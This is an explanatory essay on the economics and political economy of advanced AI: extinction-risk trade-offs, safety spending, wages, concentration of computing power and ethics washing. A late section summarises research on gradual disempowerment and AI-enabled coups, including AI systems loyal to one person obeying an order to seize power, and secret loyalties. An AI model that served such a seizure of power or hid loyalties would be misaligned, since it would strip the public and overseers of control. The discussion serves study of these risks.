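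Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69 units. *Risk aversion* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1. When risk aversion is 2, no amount of consumption can make life worth more than 7 units.

Consuming ten times as much raises the worth of life from 6 to 8.3 with logarithmic utility, and to 6.9 with a risk aversion of 2. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the new worth exceeds 6. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%, in the first case and 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%, in the second. If AI offered unlimited consumption, the second limit would rise only to 14%, while logarithmic utility would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this last result unappealing, and many economists assume a risk aversion above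 1, the value that logarithmic utility implies.

### Growth, extinction and longer lives

In one version of Jones's model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. People should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from another year of AI (1% × 10 = 10%) then equals the gain. With logarithmic utility, they should continue for 40 years, accepting a 33% risk of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk to become 57% richer. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, because a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption and the expected loss in the first year (2% × 6 = 12%) exceeds the 10% gain.

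In a richer version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculated the highest acceptable risk of extinction:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

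At a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in exchange for unlimited consumption is about 7%, half the 14% in the simple gamble, because ordinary growth would bring half of the gain anyway.

Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and mortality adds another 1%. Halving mortality reduces the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and justifies a 25% risk of catastrophe even if nobody gets richer. The value of extra years of life also diminishes more slowly than the value of extra income. But this argument supports taking the risk only if the medical advances depend on the dangerous AI. If safer systems could deliver most of them a little later, there would be much less to gain from taking the risk.

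### How much is it worth spending on safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI will be developed and asked how much people should pay to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this amount would justify spending 5–10% of income a year, provided the spending removed the whole risk.

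Jones's model allows for less effective spending. The baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Half of that risk is unavoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, though it was zero in a third of them. Counting the welfare of one future generation raised the baseline share to 29.5%.

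These shares look too high on the model's own assumptions. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Spending that much would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The formula in the March 2025 version appears to compare the benefits with one year of lower consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If it counted all ten years, the baseline case would justify no spending.

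Heavy spending is therefore justified only if the risk is larger or can be reduced more effectively. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

### Is it better to wait?

Jones considers a gamble that people must either take or refuse, but they can also adopt a technology slowly and watch what happens. Suppose a new technology would bring gains of 10 in its first year but has a 10% chance of doing permanent harm worth 200. If a year of trials would reveal the harm, waiting forgoes at most 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20. If the technology were twice as powerful, with both the gains and the possible harm doubled, waiting would forgo at most 20 and avoid an expected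 loss of 40, so the case for waiting would be stronger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the adoption of a new technology across many sectors. In the model, adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt too fast because others bear part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz reported in 2023 that a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions in particular sectors, might work best.

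The economist Joshua Gans argues in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* that a pause makes sense only if people can learn during it. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, slow adoption delays the discovery. This is a good reason to try systems whose mistakes people can reverse, such as a chatbot that gives poor advice, but not systems that might kill everyone, because nobody would survive to apply the lesson.

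Developers can also use a delay to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a developer whose computing power doubles every six months. After a year of safety research, it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use some of the rest for more safety research.

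In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan's plan reduces the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The plan also requires safety research to reach a minimum level of productivity, which nobody has measured. Below that level, the developer can't keep both the monthly risk and the total delay within the limits Gan assumes.

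### Could faster growth be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) questions whether slowing technological progress reduces risk. Suppose existing technology creates a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year until better technology removes the risk. If that takes 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 22%. If it takes 25 years, the chance is 12%, and if progress stops for good, catastrophe is eventually certain.

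Wealth may also make people more careful. Rich societies have more to lose than poor ones and fewer urgent uses for their money, so they can more easily give up some consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that annual risk can therefore rise and then fall as technology improves, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". This also depends on the curvature of utility, since lasting survival is possible in their main model only if risk aversion is above 1. Their central estimate is 1.5, at which the limit in the opening gamble would be 19%. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of survival from 65% by only about 0.7 percentage points.

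The argument is weaker for *transition risk*, which comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If training each new model carries a fixed risk, training the same models sooner doesn't change the total risk, though stopping would lower it. Without a policy response, speeding up increases the total risk if doubling the pace more than doubles the annual risk. That could happen in AI if safety researchers need time to study one model before developers build the next.

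The main model also speeds up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures don't, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Their optimistic results also assume good policy, which competing developers may not follow. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 draft linked risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. In the 2024 version, risk depends on technology, which partly answers this objection. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and could easily be high. For AI policy, it is more useful to ask which technologies to speed up than how fast technology should grow overall.

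### Whose lives and whose risk?

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In Jones's model, giving them more weight reduces the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. At a risk aversion of 2, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This is because the combined rate of discounting and mortality falls from 0.55% to 0.05% a year, which makes the future worth about eleven times as much.

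Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction in return for longer lives. That figure depends partly on the assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixed the number of births, doubling life expectancy justified a risk of up to 50%. Even that figure assumes that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, whereas many people think the risk of extinction is worse. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development mainly because it would benefit people alive today. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects to using consumption, total utility and survival as the measure, because they leave out much of what makes a life good.

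People alive today would also disagree about the gamble. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept an extinction risk of up to 26% for a tenfold gain in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6%. Both would face the same risk, and no AI company has asked for their consent. The calculation assumes that the poorer person would receive the tenfold gain, which depends on who owns the AI.

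People with logarithmic utility should use AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1% but not at all if it is 2%, and Jones calls both figures "completely made up". The surveyed researchers' lower median of 5% is almost equal to the 4.9% limit for fast growth at a risk aversion of 2. The model can therefore show what someone has to believe to support development, but not whether those beliefs are right.

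### How economists took up the subject

Trammell and Korinek note that mainstream economists had not yet begun to analyse the possibility of a technological singularity when Anders Sandberg surveyed models of it in 2013. Most of those models did not explain how AI would fit into standard economics. In 2017 the University of Chicago polled leading economists about robots and AI, but did not ask them about catastrophe. The economists mostly agreed that the benefits could be large enough to compensate the workers who lost out, but were divided on whether long-term unemployment would rise substantially.

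By 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading journal, had published *The AI Dilemma* and *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In January 2025 the profession's main American conference held a session on transformative AI, where Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented their model. Jones at first thought the question of safety spending "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", but he presented an answer at a Stanford conference that September. DT Next reported that the National Bureau of Economic Research was collecting the conference papers into a book because journals could take years to publish them. AI companies and policy institutes were also starting to publish economic models.

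### Growth, wages and unemployment

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled what AI might do to the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, published the paper in September. It gives three scenarios without assigning them probabilities:

| Change | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effects on work |
|---|---|---|
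| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive jobs falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Wages in cognitive jobs, such as management and office work, are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher because AI can't do that work and the rest of the economy has become more productive.

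The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60% to 45%. Since 45% of an economy that is 32% larger is about the same amount as 60% of the original, workers as a group gain nothing, and almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. This matters for Jones's gamble, which assumes that everyone's consumption rises together.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's progress and use came close to the substantial scenario. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, advances in robotics and some of the feedback that could make growth explode, so it can't show whether the gains would be worth the risk, and it may understate how fast the economy could change.

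Over a longer period, wages can rise even if the labour share falls. If output grew a hundredfold and the labour share fell from 60% to 3%, workers would earn five times as much in total. But Trammell and Korinek show that wages can fall if investors start buying robots instead of equipment that helps workers. For example, a café owner who replaces the espresso machines with robot kiosks leaves the baristas with less equipment to use. Scarcity of land and other natural resources can also hold wages down.

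*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much economic growth people would give up by keeping AI as a tool under human control. In the model, an economy with autonomous AI agents grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster until 2045 than one that keeps AI as a tool. A few simulations with enormous growth raise that average, and the median difference is 2.6 points. The report assumes that developers have solved the problem of aligning these agents.

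The benefits of restricting AI, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of present GDP to make up for the lost growth. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. Keeping AI as a tool would therefore be worth the lost growth if autonomous agents added at least 1 to 2.4 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

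## What do AI ethics scholars say about the economic power of AI firms?

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for 2030, almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The model takes the ownership of capital as given, whereas political economists start by asking how the owners acquired it. Verdegem (2022) writes in *Dismantling AI capitalism* that political economists who study communication technology ask who has the power to make decisions about it and who benefits from those decisions. A critical branch of the field, influenced by Marx but not limited to his ideas, studies how unequal power persists.

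The café example shows how political economy differs from analysing incentives. The manager could earn €50,000 elsewhere, so the owner offered him a base of €40,000 and a bonus of €25,000 for a good year. If one company then bought every other café in town and his next-best job paid only €30,000, the owner could cut his base pay to €20,000 and keep the bonus the same. The manager would still accept the job and work hard. His incentives would be unchanged, so an economist looking only at incentives would find nothing wrong with the new contract. A political economist would ask who owns the cafés, who let one company buy them, and who washes the dishes.

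### Data as a raw material

Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google collect far more information about people than they need to run their services, and turn the surplus into "prediction products", such as estimates of which advertisement someone will click. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compared this to colonialism in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), because companies treat records of people's lives as free for the taking, much as colonisers treated land. Verdegem draws on both books, and on Jathan Sadowski's definition of data extraction as taking data without meaningful consent or fair compensation.

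Paying people for their data might change little. If a company made a profit of $10 billion a year from the data of a billion people, splitting all of it equally would give each person $10. Someone who withheld her data would lose the service and cost the company almost nothing. Verdegem proposes a commons instead, in which society would have a larger say in how AI develops and who receives the value.

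"Extraction" is a slightly misleading word because, unlike coal taken from the ground, data stays with a person after a company copies it. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Jones and Tonetti argued that wide sharing can bring large gains because many firms can use the same data at once. But they found that firms that own data may hoard it to keep out rivals and may give too little weight to privacy, and that letting consumers own it could work much better. Some mainstream economists therefore agree with the critics that ownership of data matters. Copying can also hurt the person who made the original. For example, an illustrator may lose commissions to a model that learned from her pictures.

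### The people who label the data

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) followed AI's supply chain through places such as a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse. Crawford argued that people who think of AI as pure software overlook the minerals, energy and badly paid work that go into it. Much of that work is labelling the images and text used to train models.

Kotaro Hara and colleagues measured the pay for such small online tasks in a 2018 study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post them. A browser plug-in recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. Counting unpaid work such as looking for tasks, the median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse to help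 OpenAI build a filter. Under its contract, OpenAI paid the workers' employer $12.50 an hour, which also had to cover the employer's other costs.

An economist might answer that people take these jobs because their other options are worse, so a campaign that drove the work away could leave them poorer. That is a serious objection to boycotts, but it doesn't show that the pay is fair, because the café manager would also accept his reduced salary. The figures don't cover all data work, since developers now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and mark training examples at much higher rates.

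### Who owns the computers?

Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism* (2017) explained why digital markets tend to concentrate. A service with more users collects more data, which helps it improve and attract still more users. Verdegem adds that the largest companies own most of the computing power and buy up talent by acquiring AI companies. By one count he cites, Apple had acquired 29 since 2010 and Google 15.

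Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2018 that data has diminishing returns. A program learns much less from the millionth photograph of a dog than from the thousandth. This weakens Srnicek's loop, but it does not help a newcomer who can't afford the computers.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, focused on computing power in its report *Artificial Power* (2025). It argued that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not just whether ChatGPT is useful. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to AI developers, so they earn money whichever developer succeeds. OpenAI, for example, was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services and had promised Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

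Spending since then has been enormous. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Compared with all US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

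The percentages are rough because the spending is worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses. By October, the spending forecast for the five companies, with SpaceX in place of Oracle, had reached as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

These sums support the claim that few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, but they don't show that the market is a monopoly. A monopolist usually holds back supply to keep prices high, whereas these companies are adding capacity as fast as they can. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. AI Now wrote that the largest firms can gamble on AI because "the house always wins", but Wachter and Wachter think these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. If some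 of them failed, the survivors might face less competition than they do now.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows that the company had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

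The filing contradicts one of AI Now's claims. In 2025 the institute wrote that no profitable use of AI existed or was even on the horizon. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so the filing doesn't settle whether the industry's investments will pay off.

AI Now's argument about computing power holds up better. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. Whoever owns computers during a shortage can charge a high price for them. Anthropic plans to replace much of this capacity with dedicated infrastructure, including its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Hart's theory of the power plant and the coal mine would predict this, since a company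 that depends on one input has reason to control it. Economists and political economists are thus both interested in who owns the inputs, though Hart asks which owner would make the best investments, while AI Now asks what the owner can then do to everyone else.

Legal control of Anthropic also rests with a few people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the October version as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. On his reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern it. People who buy shares will have little say in what the company does.

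### Do cheaper models weaken the largest firms?

Economists can point to signs of competition. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have been. The best models that anyone can download for free are only months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that raised its prices sharply would give customers a reason to switch.

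AI Now answered a version of this argument after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Suppose a café pays €10 a month for a booking assistant, of which €6 goes to a cloud company for computing and €4 to the model's developer. A free model that works equally well removes the €4, but the cloud company still collects €6, or €12 if the lower price doubles the assistant's use. Shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day that DeepSeek's release cut the chipmaker Nvidia's share price by almost 17%.

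This explains well why cheap models needn't hurt the owners of data centres. But those owners also compete with each other. If the new data centres provide more capacity than customers want, the €6 will fall too, and the owners will still have to pay for the buildings. AI Now expects demand to keep up, partly because cloud companies work hard to encourage it. The high price of short-term capacity suggests demand was keeping up in the autumn of 2026.

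Users also gain much more than they pay. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the benefit of generative AI to Americans by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for the companies. This is hard to reconcile with AI Now's claim that the benefits go to companies, not the public.

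AI Now's strongest reply is that people mostly don't choose how AI affects them. A survey of users leaves out the job applicant whom an AI program rejects, the tenant whose landlord uses one to set rents, and the illustrator who loses commissions. AI can greatly benefit its users while seriously harming other people, and adding up the dollars would not tell us whether the people who lose had any say.

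### Who pays for research?

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded AI Now, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that if companies also influence the researchers who study AI, the public may not hear about the harm. From about 2012, AI improved mainly because researchers applied much more data and computing power to existing methods. A few companies controlled both, so university researchers came to depend on those companies.

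Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tested part of this story with 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated 2012 as a turning point because a program trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest that year, which surprised the field. To estimate what would have happened without that turning point, they combined data from conferences outside AI into a "synthetic" comparison. Suppose large firms' papers at an AI conference rose from 20 a year to 60, while the comparison, which had followed the same trend before 2012, rose from 20 to 30. They would then attribute the 30 extra papers to the change in AI research.

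They found that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the comparison implied, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 5 fewer. Since the richest universities gained almost as much as the firms, this looks more like rich institutions pulling ahead of poor ones than industry replacing universities. The evidence that computing power caused the gap is weaker. It rests partly on the wording of the papers, which shows that large firms worked more on deep learning, but firms also had more data and could pay higher salaries, which could also explain the gap.

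Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked at money. They compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which had funded scientists in order to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants and awards from 14 companies. Among those whose funding they could determine, these shares had ties to the companies:

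| | Direct funding | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 52% | 84% |
| Professors working on AI | 58% | 88% |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics | 58% | 97% |

The 97% figure (32 of 33 people) includes old internships and leaves out 16 professors whose history was unclear. Counting those 16, the share of ethics researchers with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%. Ethics researchers were also no more likely than other AI researchers to have had direct funding, so the table is not evidence that companies singled out their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. Court cases forced tobacco companies to reveal their motives, and nothing similar has happened in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can shape what researchers choose to study even if nobody intends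 it to, but they measured only who received money and did not test whether it changed the research.

Industry funding is also less common than these four universities suggest. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues studied 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences for *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The industry share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. But 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding. The funding might not explain this difference, because companies may pick researchers who are already successful. The 10% is a minimum, since the study counts only funding that authors acknowledge.

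### Ethics principles in place of law

By early 2020, companies, governments and other organisations had published at least 167 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in 2019 that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid restrictions that courts could enforce. Critics call this *ethics washing*.

In the earlier example of the AI lab, another month of testing cost the lab 10 and was worth only 5 to it. If the lab publishes a promise to test, neither number changes unless someone punishes it for breaking the promise. But the promise may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. A 2020 survey of 211 software companies found that ethics guidelines had no notable effect on what the companies did. Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 22 guidelines that year and found that the most common topics were accountability, privacy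 and fairness, which engineers can treat as technical problems. The guidelines rarely discussed topics like care or social welfare.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the group that wrote the European Union's AI guidelines. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. In 2019 he complained that industry representatives had got the phrase "red lines" removed. The EU still passed a law, the AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring but exempts military systems. In Europe, principles may have delayed regulation or prepared the way for it, and it is hard to tell which without knowing what legislators would have done otherwise.

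### The votes against data centres

The clearest public resistance to AI companies in 2026 was to their data centres. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that American voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November, approving five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require reviews of some developments. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 of 47 results against data centres by mid-November.

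*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these concerns and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought data centres for years. An economist would recognise higher bills and pollution as externalities and might suggest compensating the neighbours, but that would not satisfy people who object that nobody consulted them. In July, the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, and residents collected signatures to force a vote on the financing.

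The results show that AI companies can't always set the rules, which fits AI Now's view that their power is less secure than it looks. They don't measure national opinion, because contests like these tend to happen where people are already angry. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that the focus on data centres distracts people from AI companies' concentrated power and political influence. A local ban doesn't change who owns the chips or the models. If enough towns refuse new data centres, computing power will become scarcer, and the companies with existing data centres will be able to charge more for it.

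## Where do the safety and ethics accounts of AI firms conflict?

Suppose a café chain buys an AI program to plan its baristas' shifts. The program sends people home without pay whenever rain keeps customers away, which cuts the baristas' combined monthly wages from €30,000 to €27,000. Many safety researchers would call the program aligned because it does exactly what the owner wants and hides nothing from her. The baristas might ask why only the owner's wishes count.

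### Aligned with whom?

LaCroix treats alignment as a matter of degree and as relative to particular people. A system can be misaligned because its designers write down the wrong goal, because they can't check what it does, or because people disagree about what it should do. LaCroix divides these people into "shareholders", who build, sell, use or regulate the system (whether or not they own shares), and "stakeholders", whom the system affects. The most serious conflicts arise when the two groups are different people.

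LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. A police force wants less crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so developers train the predictive program on arrests. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has twice as many patrols and so twice as many arrests. The program sends more officers there, and the next year's arrests seem to confirm its prediction. The police may be satisfied with the program, but the residents cannot inspect or correct it.

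Aligning the program with "human values" would not help much, because the values everyone shares, such as fairness, are too vague to program. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was easier to align because it has one precise task that few people dispute.

Safety researchers can accept much of this. Christiano's 2018 definition already includes a principal, since it calls an AI aligned with an operator if it tries to do what that operator wants. The researchers' best reply is that almost everyone agrees on some goals. The owner and the baristas disagree about wages, but none of them wants an AI that could kill them all. If the baristas won seats on the company's board, the board would still have to get the program to follow its decisions.

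The conflict is therefore mostly about priorities. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years want to solve the control problem first. Ethics scholars can answer that once that problem is solved, whoever controls those systems will have little reason to share power.

LaCroix goes too far in claiming that nobody can measure misalignment when goals are complex. LaCroix argues that anyone who could measure the gap between a proxy and the true goal would use that measure to build a better proxy. But a measure can be impractical for training and still work for spot checks. A panel of residents and experts could review 100 of the policing program's decisions, even if it could never review a million.

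### Does talk of extinction serve the firms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the fear that AI could cause human extinction to a set of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope that technology will transform humanity, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) argues that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the same beliefs inspired both the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the warnings that AGI could kill everyone. Gebru and Torres also object that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and would prefer that developers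 build systems with narrow, stated purposes.

There is good evidence that the warnings helped start the race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting future founders interested and helping DeepMind find funding. But the history of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. The TESCREAL label also groups Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, with others in the same movements who want to speed it up. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the TESCREAL critique resembles a conspiracy theory and overlooks left-wing transhumanists.

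Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. They use "the Project of AI" for the network of companies, financiers and infrastructure behind the technology. A "decoy" is an issue that draws critics' attention away from this network and can even recruit them into helping it. Three of their five decoys bear directly on safety:

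- **Safety.** Companies warn of extinction and present themselves as best placed to prevent it, which gives them a reason to keep building.
- **Inevitability.** If AGI is coming anyway, the "good guys" must win the race, so governments should support them and ignore objections. People who tell this story like to mention the Manhattan Project, but leave out the nuclear scientists' guilt and their later work against proliferation.
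- **Regulation.** Established companies ask for rules and then help to write them. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI developers, but he later fell in line with President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI.

Vertesi and colleagues criticise their own field too. An ethics scholar who removes bias from a product, or invites local people to help design it, may make the product seem inevitable without changing who owns it.

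This theory is hard to refute, because if warnings, criticism and regulation can all strengthen the industry, almost any event fits it. But Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of it, the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence against the claim, but it doesn't show whether such talk distracts legislators or donors.

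Many safety researchers also blame commercial pressure. In race models, competition is a source of danger, and in October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. These researchers distrust the companies' motives, as Vertesi and colleagues do, but think the danger is real.

### Correcting the market or redistributing power

In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to test for another month, a charge of 95 made it run the test. The charge leaves the lab 5 worse off, because it pays 10 for the delay to avoid a risk it valued at 5. It would therefore spend up to 5 on lobbying to stop the charge. The public gains 95, but if 95 million people share this equally, each gains a millionth of a unit and has little reason to spend an afternoon fighting the lobbyists. Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective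 Action* (1965). A government can correct a market only if it has enough power to resist the firms in that market, so economists who recommend a charge also need to consider political economy.

Vertesi and colleagues would target power directly through higher taxes on capital gains, fewer tax loopholes and stronger antitrust enforcement. They prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant platforms treat other companies, to its AI Act, which often lets companies assess the risks of their own systems.

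These remedies can clash with safety. In the 2013 race model, adding teams often made disaster more likely. Splitting a large lab into several could reduce its political influence but add competitors to the race. Licensing may slow the race, but it would do so by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. Some antitrust measures avoid this conflict. For example, a government could stop cloud companies from owning stakes in AI developers, which wouldn't create any new developers.

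### Safety research on concentrated power

Safety researchers have increasingly studied concentrated power as a danger in its own right. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what people want. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, they would have less reason to do so. A government that got 90% of its revenue from AI companies would have more reason to fear upsetting them than upsetting its citizens.

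In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route. People who seize power have always needed helpers, who could refuse. A human scheduler might refuse to cheat the baristas, but a program perfectly aligned with the owner would do it. Likewise, an AI army loyal to one person would obey that person's order to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse such orders, outsiders to check systems for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems.

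This is close to LaCroix's point that a system can serve one principal at everyone else's expense. It also means technical progress on alignment could make concentrated power more dangerous. The two fields still differ on timing, because these safety papers are mostly about power that AI might create, while ethics scholars object to power companies already have.

They also support some of the same measures. LaCroix recommends liability, transparency rules, audits and incident reporting, as do many safety researchers. But two disputes in 2026 showed that the details of such measures matter a great deal.

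### The bill that Anthropic circulated

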